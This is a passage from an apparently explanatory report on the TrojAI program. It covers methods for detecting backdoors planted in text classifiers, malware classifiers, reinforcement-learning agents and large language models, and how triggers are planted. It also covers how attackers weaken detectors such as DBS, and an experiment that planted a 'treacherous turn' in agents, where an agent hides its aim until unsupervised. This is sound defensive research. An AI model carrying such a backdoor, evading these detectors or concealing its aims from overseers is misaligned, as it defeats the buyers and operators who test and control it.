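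In the four-word example, the search might end with probabilities of 0.39 for "actor", 0.35 for "sunset", 0.24 for "candle" and 0.02 for "plot". The average embedding is 3.06, which activates the trojan. PICCOLO then tries the most likely words one by one and in pairs. "Candle" ranks third, but it activates the trojan on its own. If a word or pair changes the answer on more than 90% of the sentences, PICCOLO reports a trojan.

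PICCOLO blends whole words because a search that blends tokens can combine tokens that do not belong to the same word. BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", and when PICCOLO raises the probability of "immensity", it raises all three together. GBDA, an earlier method that chooses each token separately, produced "im", "van" and "duty", which worked on at most 70% of the sentences.

This still leaves long phrases, where a scanner may find one or two of the words but not enough to set off the trojan. The odd seven-word phrase quoted above is a trigger from the April 2021 round. None of its words worked alone or in pairs. Three of them, "discern belief commentator", did work together, but "commentator" ranked only 330th among the likely words. PICCOLO therefore has a second test, which measures how strongly the model reacts to a suspected word such as "belief":

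1. It inserts the word into half of a set of ordinary sentences and runs all of them through the language network. The network summarizes each sentence as a list of numbers.
2. It trains a simple linear model to tell from the summary whether the word was present. The linear model's weights, θ, show which numbers in the summary record the word's presence.
3. It varies each number in the summary across its normal range and measures how much this moves the final decision towards the suspected target class. The results form a second list, *I*.
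4. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products: *d* = θ₁*I*₁ + θ₂*I*₂ + …

The total *d* is large when the numbers that record the word's presence also determine the model's answer. The summary records the presence of almost any word. In an experiment with 500 random words, the linear models detected a word's presence with an average accuracy above 90%. But a clean model is unlikely to base its decision on those numbers, whereas a trojaned model has learned to do so for at least some of its trigger words. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at 170. For "belief" in the trojaned model, *d* was 193, while the largest value in a clean model they used for comparison was 119.

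Both parts of PICCOLO's design improve its accuracy. On the test models from April 2021, its accuracy was 0.907. It fell to 0.819 when the developers blended tokens instead of words, and to 0.769 without the second test.

PICCOLO's fixed vocabulary is also a weakness. When the developers planted triggers made of words outside its 7,000 words, PICCOLO detected only 53% to 58% of the trojaned models. Enlarging the vocabulary to include the triggers raised this to between 83% and 87%, but larger vocabularies need more memory.

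### DBS: force the blend to become one word

The same group's next scanner tries to recover the trigger itself. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, also blend tokens, but they gradually force the blend towards a single one. Each token *j* has an adjustable score *wⱼ*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

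share of token *j* = exp(*wⱼ*/λ) / sum of exp(*wₖ*/λ) over all tokens *k*

The number λ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the shares similar, while a low one gives nearly everything to the token with the highest score. DBS starts at a high temperature, where many blends work and a good one is easy to find. Starting low doesn't work well because the search jumps between single tokens and gets stuck on one that has no effect. DBS checks the loss, which is low when the inserted blend reliably produces the target answer. If the loss is low enough, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores.

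The table applies this to the four invented words, with scores of 1.0 for "actor", 0.5 for "candle", 0.9 for "sunset" and −2 for "plot". DBS would keep adjusting the scores at each temperature, but here they stay fixed to simplify the arithmetic.

| Temperature | actor | candle | sunset | plot | Blended embedding | Trojan works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 3.06 | yes |
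| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 2.92 | yes |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 2.82 | yes |
| 0.125 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 2.62 | no |

The blend worked only because "actor" and "sunset" balanced each other, and it fails once "actor" dominates. DBS raises the temperature to 0.625 and changes the scores at random. Suppose they are now 0.4, 1.4, 0.2 and −1. The blend works again, and halving the temperature twice raises the share of "candle" to 94% and then to more than 99%. The trojan still works each time, because "candle" sets it off on its own.

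The real trigger must have a very low loss because the attacker trained the model to respond to it, so a high loss means that the search has not found it. Most searches of this kind don't allow this check, because nobody knows how good the best answer would be.

DBS repeats the search for each possible target class and reports a trojan if the lowest loss is below a threshold. Its developers set the threshold using a quarter of each round's public training models. That was only 12 models in the April 2021 round, which makes DBS more practical for a buyer than a method that needs hundreds.

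DBS's developers tested it on 1,584 models from the April, May and September 2021 rounds. On the three test sets, its accuracy was 0.954 for sentiment, 0.916 for named entities and 0.905 for question answering, with average scan times of 202, 599 and 532 seconds. The best of the older methods scored 0.854, 0.897 and 0.783. DBS also outperformed PICCOLO, which scored 0.907 on the sentiment models. These were the developers' own tests, not sequestered ones.

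An attacker who knows how DBS works can train the trojan to have a higher loss, but this makes the trojan less reliable. When Shen and colleagues tried this, DBS's accuracy fell to between 0.55 and 0.65, and the attack success rate fell to about 50% or less.

### Scores in the text rounds

PICCOLO had an AUC of about 0.9 in its developers' tests on 3,839 models, against 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, which trains a second network to generate triggers. Most of the models came from TrojAI, but 480 came from two published attacks that use sentence structure or paraphrasing as the trigger. PICCOLO was still at least 90% accurate on these, although it searches only for words. The attacks had filled the poisoned training data with certain words and expressions, such as "when you", which the models had learned to react to.

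PICCOLO placed first on the leaderboard in April and May 2021. The table shows the strongest entries' results in each text round. For September 2021 and January 2022, the AUC is an average over the leading team's better detectors, so the best single entry may have scored slightly higher.

| Round | Task | Public training models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 (5) | sentiment | 1,656 | 0.96 |
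| April 2021 (6) | sentiment | 48 | 0.94 |
| May 2021 (7) | named entities | 192 | 0.92 |
| September 2021 (8) | question answering | 120 | 0.93 |
| January 2022 (9) | all three | 210 | 0.89 |
| August 2023 (15) | question answering | 120 | 0.99 |

The March 2021 score is the least informative. Many triggers in the public training models also appeared in the test models, so a detector could learn those triggers instead of a general way to find trojans. The evaluators found that teams solved the round immediately and that some of the supposedly clean models were poisoned. They left the round out of their later analysis. Even PICCOLO's entry in this round relied partly on a classifier trained on the public models.

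The April round is a better test because it came with only 48 public models. PICCOLO's AUC was 0.943 on the test models and 0.918 on the holdout models, compared with 0.919 and 0.907 for the best competing entries. Its lead was only about 0.01 on the holdout models, which nobody could have tuned a detector to.

### What the weights showed

Weight analysis had mixed results on text. An SRI detector that used only weights had an AUC of 0.77 in the mixed round of January 2022. In August 2023, ICSI's weight statistics reached 0.95 on question answering and the linear classifier reached 0.97. The best entry, from the Purdue and Rutgers group, reached 0.99.

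The whole difference can't be attributed to the rounds, because the methods also differed. SRI's detector reduced the weights to histograms and ignored the order of the network's layers. The same approach scored only 0.68 on the image classifiers of September 2022, where the linear classifier scored 0.99. But the rounds differed in ways that affect weight analysis. The mixed round had nine network designs and 210 public models, or about 23 per design. The August 2023 round had three designs with about 40 models each, all trained for the same task.

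The linear classifier also benefited from subtracting a reference model's weights from those of the model under test, which leaves mainly the changes made by later training. Without this step, its AUC on question answering fell from 0.97 to 0.90. A buyer could do the same if they know which public model the vendor started from, but not if the network was trained from scratch.

### Signatures in attention and in the model's outputs

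SRI's team also looked for signs of trojans in how language models process text. Transformers such as BERT use attention, which determines how much each word influences the network's representation of the others. In a clean model, attention depends on the context. The team found that in trojaned BERT models, attention shifts to the trigger whatever the surrounding sentence is about. This shift can distinguish trojaned models from clean ones, but it appears only when the input contains the trigger, so a detector still needs plausible candidate triggers to try.

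A second SRI method, TABDet, deals with the shortage of reference models by learning from several tasks at once. This is difficult because the models' outputs have different shapes. A sentiment classifier gives a few scores for a whole review, while a named-entity recognizer gives scores for every word. TABDet runs each model on inputs with candidate triggers and summarizes the final scores by their quantiles, such as the median, so every task produces a list of the same length. One classifier can then learn from all three kinds of model. Reese and colleagues report that it worked better than classifiers made for a single task.

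### Which trojans were hardest to find

As in the image rounds, the evaluators analysed the better detectors' errors. Trigger type often had the largest effect on these errors, though the direction of the effect varied.

- In September 2021, detectors were right for 91% of the question-answering models with single-word triggers but only 77% of those with phrases. They were right for 74% when the trigger had to be in the passage rather than the question.
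- In the mixed round of January 2022, they were right for only 32% of the models with phrase triggers for named-entity recognition, so they missed about two-thirds of these trojans. The figure rests on only about 17 models. For phrase triggers in sentiment models it was 66%.
- In May 2021, the hardest trigger for named-entity recognition was instead one of the word triggers, at 47%.

Phrases are harder because, as PICCOLO's developers pointed out, a search seldom recovers all the words. The task alone changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points in the mixed round, so named-entity recognition was hard only in combination with certain triggers.

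Network design had no clear effect in September 2021 or January 2022, but it did in other rounds. In May 2021, detectors were right for 78% of the models that used BERT and 87% of the rest. In August 2023, design was one of the main factors, while no trigger setting made a noticeable difference. Detectors were right for 94% of MobileBERT models but only 74% of those based on Tiny RoBERTa, a similarly compact network.

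The evaluators' figures also imply that in April 2021 the better detectors missed roughly 15% of the trojaned models and flagged roughly 8% of the clean ones. In August 2023 they missed about 24% and flagged about 10%, even though their average AUC was 0.935. A buyer who relied on one of the 2023 detectors at the evaluators' threshold would have accepted nearly one in four of the trojaned models.

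## Malware classifiers and reinforcement-learning agents

Many of the models in TrojAI's cybersecurity and reinforcement-learning rounds were tiny compared with its language models. The average PDF malware classifier took up 0.17 megabytes, about 1/1,500 the size of the average model in the mixed text round of January 2022. On small networks, weight analysis was often as accurate as any other method and much faster. ICSI's detector took about ten minutes to process all 120 test models in the PDF round.

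### How a trojan shows in the weights

The University of California San Diego's team worked on a simple case. A classifier's last layer has one row of weights for each class. The network multiplies the features it finds in the input by each row and picks the class with the highest total. In most common designs, these features can't be negative. A trojan that works on every class must make the network pick the target class whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the input contains, so the target's row tends to have unusually large positive weights.

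The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the range. If the rows of a five-class model add up to 4, 5, 6, 7 and 19, the gap is 12, the range is 15 and Q is 0.8. This is above 0.71, the usual cut-off for five values at 95% confidence, so the last class looks like a trojan's target. Row sums also vary between clean networks of different designs, and reference models help set a better cut-off.

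ICSI's detector covers the whole network. It summarizes each layer, or each channel within a layer, with a set of statistics, which Reese and colleagues describe. These include the mean, the extremes and a histogram of the weights. They also include a norm, which measures the overall size of a layer's weights, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in each of several independent directions.

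In an invented example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs initially passes each input through unchanged. Planting a trojan adds 0.5 to all four of its weights.

| Statistic | Clean layer | Trojaned layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, row by row | 1, 0 and 0, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, 1.5 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Largest weight | 1 | 1.5 |
| Frobenius norm (square root of the sum of squared weights) | 1.41 | 2.24 |
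| Singular values | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Stable rank (squared norm divided by squared largest singular value) | 2 | 1.25 |

The change doubles the layer's response when both inputs rise together but doesn't affect its response to a difference between them, so it alters only one singular value. This lowers the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter.

None of these values means much alone, because clean networks vary too. ICSI's team therefore computes them for reference models and trains an ordinary classifier on the results, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

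### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

The linear classifier that did so well on some image and text rounds skips the summaries. It is the subject of *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which IARPA funded. It works in four steps:

1. It subtracts the weights of a known clean model, the step that improved its score on question answering. Suppose a weight is 0.412 in the public model, 0.409 in a clean descendant and 0.431 in a trojaned one. The differences are −0.003 and 0.019, which are easier to tell apart than the weights themselves.
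2. It rescales each block of weights, so that blocks with large values do not dominate.
3. It keeps the 25 blocks that best separate the clean reference models from the trojaned ones. Within those blocks it ranks every weight by how far its own AUC lies from 0.5, and keeps the top 1,000.
4. It fits a logistic regression to the weights that remain.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

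*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*))

Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the selected weights of the model under test. The coefficients *w* and the offset *b* are the same for every model and are fitted by minimizing the cross-entropy on the reference models.

This method compares weights at the same position in different networks, but the neurons in a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, does not change what the network computes. Similar neurons end up in different places when networks start from different random weights, and an attacker could also shuffle them on purpose. Shuffling changes a list of raw weights but leaves means, histograms and singular values the same.

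The remedy is to sort the weights in each block by size. The invented models below have one weight for each of three neurons.

| Model | Truth | Weights as delivered | Weights sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| B | clean | 0.1, 0.4, −0.2 | −0.2, 0.1, 0.4 |
| C | trojaned | −0.3, 0.9, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.1, 0.9 |
| D | trojaned | 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 | −0.2, 0.2, 0.8 |

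In the delivered order, no single position separates the clean models from the trojaned ones. A formula that combined all three positions could fit these four models, but it would probably fail on a fifth whose neurons were in a different order. After sorting, the last number alone separates the two groups. With coefficients of 0, 0 and 20 and an offset of −13, the formula gives probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 for A and B, and 0.99 and 0.95 for C and D.

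Sorting helps most when networks don't share starting weights. The developers tested it on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models started from random weights. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on vision transformers that classified traffic signs. In a smaller experiment with pictures of clothing, 20 reference models were enough for an AUC above 0.95.

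However, sorting the weights discards information about which neuron each one belonged to. This information is useful when all the models start from one pretrained network and their neurons still correspond. On the ResNet models of TrojAI's September 2022 image round, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80. The size of the loss is uncertain, since a sorted version tested on the whole round still scored 0.99.

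The team from Peraton and Indiana University Bloomington points out another drawback of weight analysis for a buyer. The method gives a probability that a model contains a trojan but doesn't identify the trigger, so the buyer has nothing to demonstrate to a vendor who disputes the result. The team suggests screening models by their weights and then using trigger inversion to confirm any suspicion.

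### Trojans in malware classifiers

A malware classifier decides whether a file or a stream of network traffic is harmful. An attacker wants harmful items with the trigger to pass as harmless. In the PDF, Android and network-traffic rounds, the evaluators added the trigger to some of the harmless training examples and left every label correct. The model learned to treat the trigger as a sign that an item is harmless, so it would let through a harmful item that carried it.

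To choose a trigger, the evaluators used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a model's output. They took the features that mattered most to a clean model and gave them values that were very common or very rare in the data. They also made sure an attacker could build a working file with those values.

- **PDF files (December 2022, Round 12).** The models judged a file from 135 statistics, such as its page count and the number of JavaScript objects in it. A trigger fixed between 3 and 30 of them, and the evaluators kept only combinations that a valid PDF could have.
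- **Android apps (November 2023, Round 17).** The models used yes-or-no features of about 129,000 apps from 2010 to 2012. A trigger could change only the hardware and permissions that an app requests, which its developer can do by adding a few lines to one file.
- **Network traffic (February and March 2024, Rounds 18 and 19).** The models looked for botnet traffic, by which criminals direct hijacked computers. A trigger could change only the content of a packet, because changes to its header might make it invalid.
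- **Packed executables (August 2024, Round 22).** Malware authors often compress or disguise a Windows program with a tool called a packer. The models read a program's raw bytes and named the packer. The trigger was an extra section of arbitrary bytes, which made a model more likely to answer "upx", the name of a common packer.

The table compares ICSI's results with the average for the better detectors in each round. Reese and colleagues normally included a detector in this group if its AUC was at least 0.85 and its cross-entropy was below 0.5, but they had to relax both limits for the last two rounds. The average model sizes are calculated from their totals for each data set.

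| Round | Average model size | Public training models | ICSI weight statistics, AUC | Better detectors, average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF files | 0.17 MB | 120 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Android apps | 8.3 MB | 120 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Network traffic, February | 61 MB | 48 | 0.72 | |
| Network traffic, March | 61 MB | 384 | | 0.81 |
| Packed executables | 3.4 MB | 120 | | 0.72 |

The evaluators had tried to make the Android round difficult. They tested existing detection methods while designing it, and the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall and only 0.62 against one kind of attack. ICSI's statistics still reached 0.99, and three entries from the team Perspecta averaged 0.998.

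Some forms of weight analysis worked better than others. On the PDF models, an SRI detector that used histograms of the weights had an AUC of only 0.67. SRI's team then replaced the histograms with a neural network that takes the raw weights as input and whose output does not depend on the order of the neurons, which raised the AUC to 0.80. This network is practical only for small models, since ten layers with a million weights each exceeded the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

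The evaluators again found few general rules when they analyzed the errors. In the PDF round, detectors were right for 83% of the models with seven layers and 90% of the shallower ones, but in the Android round they were right for 95% of the models with five or more layers and 87% of the rest. More worrying for a buyer, detectors in the PDF round did worse on the trojaned models whose trojans worked best, meaning those that made the most mistakes on files with the trigger. They were right for 86% of these and 93% of the other trojaned models.

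### Why the network-traffic models were harder

In February 2024, ICSI's detector had an AUC of 0.72 but a cross-entropy of 0.97, which is worse than guessing, so it was making confident mistakes. No experiment isolated the cause, but the models differed from those in the PDF and Android rounds in several ways.

The most obvious difference is size, with the traffic models about seven times as large as the Android models and 360 times as large as the PDF models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* lists their network designs as ResNet18 and ResNet34, which are convolutional networks for recognizing images. To use them on traffic, the evaluators arranged the first 784 bytes of each session as a 28-by-28-pixel grayscale image.

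ICSI's team varied the size of the model while keeping the data set and the type of trigger fixed, and found that detection became less accurate as the models grew. The suggested explanation is that training has to change some weights a lot to put a trojan in a small network, but in a large one it can spread the trojan over many small changes that add up to the same effect.

Reese and colleagues call the trend plausible but do not claim to have measured the effect of size alone. They caution that a larger model yields more statistics, so the detector needs more reference models to avoid learning accidental patterns. Changing the size can also mean changing the design, and a trojan may show more clearly in a ResNet than in VGG, an older image network.

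Trojans may be harder to detect in networks with spare capacity. If a task uses most of a network, a trojan has to change weights that the task needs, and the change stands out. An easy task leaves many weights that hardly matter and can hold a trojan. Distinguishing botnet traffic from the traffic of programs such as Gmail and Skype in tiny greyscale images is probably easy for a ResNet, which can learn to sort photographs into a thousand classes.

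The February round also came with only 48 public models. A ResNet18 has about 11 million weights. Even if these weights varied independently and had nothing to do with trojans, more than a thousand of them would reach an AUC of 0.8 by chance on 24 clean and 24 trojaned reference models. A method that picks the 1,000 most predictive weights could therefore pick only weights that separate the models by chance. ICSI uses far fewer statistics than there are weights, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

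The March results suggest that the shortage of reference models was only part of the problem. That round used the same task, network designs and poisoning methods, with eight times as many public models. Still, only three detectors, all from Purdue's team, met the relaxed limits of 0.75 for AUC and 0.55 for cross-entropy. The comparison is imperfect because the evaluators also randomized the network addresses in the March data to stop the models from memorizing particular addresses instead of learning what botnet traffic looks like.

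The difficulty also extended beyond weight statistics. SRI's best result in February was an AUC of 0.71, from a method that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

Model size cannot explain why no detector met the normal limits on the packed executables, because those models were smaller than the Android ones. The evaluators' figures imply that the five best detectors correctly classified 83% of the trojaned models but only about 28% of the clean ones. A buyer who used the detectors' cut-off would have rejected nearly three out of four clean models. With an AUC of 0.72, a higher threshold would have given fewer false alarms but missed more trojans.

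### How a trojan gets into an agent

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward. Training adjusts its network to increase the reward it collects over time. An attacker changes the reward the agent receives when the trigger is present, because there is no fixed set of labeled examples to poison.

Soon after the program began, Kiourti and colleagues showed that reinforcement-learning agents can be trojaned, using a gray square in the corner of the screen in Atari games as the trigger. The evaluators thought this was too similar to the image rounds, so they built their own environments, starting with LavaWorld.

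A LavaWorld agent starts in one corner of a grid and has to reach a green square in the opposite corner. A line of lava with one safe gap crosses the grid, and stepping into the lava ends the attempt. The agent sees only the seven-by-seven block of squares in front of it. If it reaches the goal at step *t*, out of at most *T* steps, its reward is 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, so it learns to reach the goal quickly. With a limit of 100 steps, the reward is 0.82 for arriving at step 20 and 0.28 for arriving at step 80.

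During poisoned training runs, the trigger swaps the goal and the lava:

| Event at step *t* | Reward without the trigger | Reward with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the goal | 1 − 0.9*t*/*T* | 0 |
| Agent enters lava | 0 | 1 − 0.9*t*/*T* |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The evaluators mixed clean and poisoned runs and had to find a proportion that worked for each combination of environment and trigger. A successfully trojaned agent normally walks to the goal but walks into the lava when it observes the trigger.

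### From altered signals to patterns in the scene

The agent receives its view as three whole numbers for each square. LavaWorld's trigger multiplied all these numbers by one constant and added another, which produced observations that the environment never generates. To use such a trigger, an attacker would have to alter the signal between the agent's sensor and its network. Reese and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and an attacker with that much access might not need a trojan.

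The next environment, Randomized LavaWorld, therefore used a trigger that can occur in the scene itself. Lava squares are placed at random, always leaving a safe path to the goal, and the trigger is five of them in the shape of a cross. Once the agent sees the cross, the altered reward applies for the rest of the run, and only the lava squares in the cross give a reward. An attacker only needs to arrange objects where the agent will see them. A filter that looks for abnormal sensor readings would not help, since every reading is normal. The pattern may also appear by accident, so the attacker has to choose a rare one.

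In Colorful Memory (September 2024), an agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and must turn left or right towards a matching object. It can't see the first object from the end of the corridor, so its network has to keep some record of what it saw. The walls have random colours, and the trigger is a particular pattern of colours, such as a group of grey squares. The agent can't see this pattern from the end of the corridor either, so a trojaned agent must remember both the object and whether it saw the trigger. If it saw the trigger, it goes to the wrong object.

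The agent in Safety Gymnasium (October 2024) is closer to a physical robot. It drives on wheels through a three-dimensional scene towards a green target and avoids a red obstacle. It senses the direction and distance of objects around it, including cubes that wander at random. The trigger is a particular pattern of movement by these cubes, such as flanking the agent or following close behind it, which makes the agent drive at the obstacle. Reese and colleagues compare this to bystanders who set off a hidden behaviour in an autonomous vehicle by the way they move around it.

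### Detecting trojans from an agent's sensitivity to its inputs

SRI's team developed a detector that measures how an agent's outputs respond to small changes in what the agent observes. These outputs are a score for each possible action and, in most such agents, an estimate of future reward. The detector does not analyse weights or search for a trigger.

Suppose the agent is facing a lava square. In a clean agent, making the input look slightly more like lava should lower the score for moving forward. If raising one input by 0.01 lowers that score by 0.02, the sensitivity is −0.02/0.01, or −2. A trojaned agent has learned that lava sometimes brings a reward, so its sensitivity may be close to zero. In one pair of agents that the team compared, the trojaned agent showed no negative response to keep it out of the lava.

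The full table of sensitivities, one for each combination of input and output, is called a Jacobian. A LavaWorld agent has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 inputs and four outputs (three possible moves and one reward estimate), so its table has 588 entries. The detector computes this table for many ordinary situations and adds a measure of how undecided the agent is between its actions. A neural network trained on reference agents then estimates whether the agent is trojaned.

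The scores for the two rounds of 2023 allow a comparison with weight analysis.

| Detector | LavaWorld, July 2023 (Round 14) | Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 (Round 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on weights | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| ICSI weight statistics | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| SRI input sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.98, without retuning |
| Best SRI entry | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The linear classifier's cross-entropy also rose from 0.08 to 0.69, about the same as guessing. As with the network traffic, the models had grown, from an average of 0.32 megabytes to 69. The scenes and the trigger had changed too, so the worse result can't be attributed to size alone.

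The input-sensitivity score of 0.98 is the most useful of these to a buyer, because the detector had not been adjusted to the new environment. Majurski (2023), in *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*, told participants that the round would open with only one example model and that more would follow in stages. The two environments are similar, however, since both have a grid, a goal and lava, and both trojans turn lava from a danger into a reward. A trojan that made an agent take a slightly longer route, for instance, might not affect its response to danger in the same way.

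### The agent rounds of late 2024

Detectors also did well on the agents that needed memory and on those that moved through a three-dimensional scene. The table gives each team's average AUC over its better detectors, with the number of detectors in brackets.

| Team | Colorful Memory (Round 23) | Safety Gymnasium (Round 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspecta and Indiana University Bloomington | 0.923 (7) | 0.999 (1) |
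| Purdue and Rutgers | 0.981 (1) | 0.983 (1) |
| PL-GIFT | 0.964 (7) | |
| SRI | 0.955 (1) | 0.960 (1) |
| SRI and Stony Brook | 0.950 (1) | 0.932 (5) |
| All better detectors | 0.947 (17) | 0.950 (8) |

These averages leave out every detector that missed the normal limits, so they describe the successful entries rather than a typical one. The test sets were small, with 48 agents in the first round and 80 in the second. A high average could also hide a particular failure, as in Colorful Memory, where 12 of the 17 detectors misjudged the same agent.

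In both rounds, agents that did their ordinary task well were harder for detectors to classify. Detectors were right for 85% of the Colorful Memory agents with the highest rewards and 95% of the rest. In Safety Gymnasium, they were right for 84% of the agents that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time and 94% of the others. A buyer would normally test agents' performance first and reject those that did poorly, leaving the harder cases for the trojan scan.

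### An attempt to produce a treacherous turn

The evaluators also studied the "treacherous turn", a danger that can arise without an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term for an AI system that conceals an undesirable aim until people can no longer stop it. In his example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible cooperates with its operators because they would otherwise turn it off. Once they can no longer do so, it starts converting everything into paperclips.

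To see whether something similar would arise from ordinary training, the evaluators built simple environments in which a signal or another agent served as the observer. They set the rewards so that a treacherous turn would earn more reward, but no agent developed one. They easily planted the behaviour through data poisoning or by training agents to imitate examples of it.

The negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems because the agents trained only in simple environments. The planted version is more relevant to acceptance testing because its trigger can be a sign that nobody is supervising the agent. A buyer's tests are unlikely to include that condition unless someone thinks to simulate it.

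## Large language models

Two detectors reached an AUC of 1.00 in TrojAI's first round on large language models, in April 2024. But in the final report, Reese and colleagues call these models "an unsolved security challenge" and judge that they make traditional detection methods obsolete.

Both can be true because the April trojans were unusually easy to find. They paired a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response, and the two detectors looked for memorized text of this kind. An attacker can also use a topic or a date as the trigger, or train the model to word its response differently each time. There is much less evidence that anyone can find those trojans.

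### Phrases that complete themselves

A large language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the prompt and what it has written so far. Unlike a sentiment classifier, it has no short list of possible answers.

The April round had 12 public models and 12 test models. *BAIT* describes 12 of them as versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose triggers and responses were random sentences of five to 20 words. The evaluators planted the trojans by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) because training language models from scratch would have cost too much.

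One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". These words appeared together many times in a trojaned model's fine-tuning data but rarely in its original training data. When a tester prompted the model with "mercury", it generated "laboratory thermometer". It completed the hidden responses in the same way.

A detector can therefore search for a three-token trigger by trying only the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary as the first token, instead of trying about 33 trillion combinations.

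### Scoring what a model has memorized

SRI's team built a detector around this behaviour. Its memorization score splits a piece of text into a beginning *x* and an ending *y*, and measures how strongly the model links them:

score = *P*(*x*, *y*) · log [ *P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) · *P*(*y*)) ]

*P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the model produces the whole text, and *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*) are the probabilities of its two parts. Computing *P*(*y*) exactly would require summing over every possible beginning, so the team estimates it from random samples. The detector tries different places to split the text and keeps the split with the highest score.

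The invented figures below show what the score rewards. They use natural logarithms.

| Model | Beginning and ending | *P*(*x*) | *P*(*y*) | *P*(*x*, *y*) | Logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | "mercury" + "laboratory thermometer" | 0.001 | 0.00091 | 0.0009 | 6.9 | 0.0062 |
| Clean | "mercury" + "laboratory thermometer" | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 6.2 | 0.0000062 |
| Trojaned | "mercury" + "in the" | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |

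The clean model also links "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", but it rarely produces the phrase, so the score is a thousand times lower. "In the" is common after any word, so it scores zero.

The team generated text from each model and flagged the model if any sequence scored suspiciously high. This gave an AUC of 1.00 and a cross-entropy of 0.28 in the April round. The method assumes a trojaned model has stored the trigger and response as rare, distinctive sequences.

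A high score doesn't prove that a model has a trojan. The same team also used the score to help recover ordinary training text from a language model, with slightly better results than existing methods. A clean model that has memorized an unusual passage could therefore also score high, and someone would have to read the passage to decide whether it looked malicious.

### BAIT searches for the response

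The other perfect score came from BAIT, by the Purdue-led group that had developed PICCOLO and DBS. The two earlier scanners search for a trigger separately for each possible wrong answer, but a large language model's wrong answer could be any text. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ responses of seven tokens.

Shen and colleagues first tried searching for the trigger and the response together. They ran four search methods, including DBS, on a model they had trojaned themselves. After 1,000 steps, all four had a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and response had a loss of 0.1. Five older methods adapted to search for both together had an average AUC of only 0.61 on a larger set of models.

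Such a search can also return words that push a model towards the suspected answer even without a trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards a positive verdict.

BAIT searches for the attacker's response without looking for the trigger. This works because a language model learns to predict each token of a response from both the prompt and the response's earlier tokens. Suppose an attacker poisons 100 of 10,000 training examples with the response "Click here for prizes". Another 25 examples have innocent responses that start with "Click", and a few of those also match the next word or words.

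| Response so far | Examples that start this way | Next word in the hidden response | Examples that continue with it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 125 | here | 105 | 84% |
| Click here | 105 | for | 101 | 96% |
| Click here for | 101 | prizes | 100 | 99% |

Nearly every training example that contains "Click here for" continues with "prizes", so the model has almost no examples from which to learn a different ending when the trigger is absent. A tester who supplies the first word can therefore often get the rest of the sentence without knowing the trigger.

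Shen and colleagues express this as a lower bound on *Q*(*t*), the average probability of the response's token number *t* when the earlier ones are already in place, whatever the prompt:

*Q*(*t*) ≳ ε · α^(2*t*/*m*) / [ ε · α^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/*m*)) / (|*V*| − 1) ]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training examples, *m* is the length of the response and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. The model's probability of giving the full correct response is α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. The last term in the denominator accounts for clean responses that happen to use the same token, and is tiny because the vocabulary is large. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and *m* = 10 on a Llama 3 model, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first. The derivation assumes that the trigger and the response appear only in poisoned examples, and the measured probabilities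 sometimes fall below the bound.

BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a response to 20 harmless prompts. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts, adds the most likely token and repeats, up to 20 tokens. In a clean model, the sentence that follows "Click" depends on whether the prompt was about national parks, cooking or the news, while in a trojaned model it is the same every time. BAIT then averages the probabilities along each sequence and reports a trojan if the highest average exceeds 0.9. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also observed this abnormally high and steady confidence, which they call "sequence lock".

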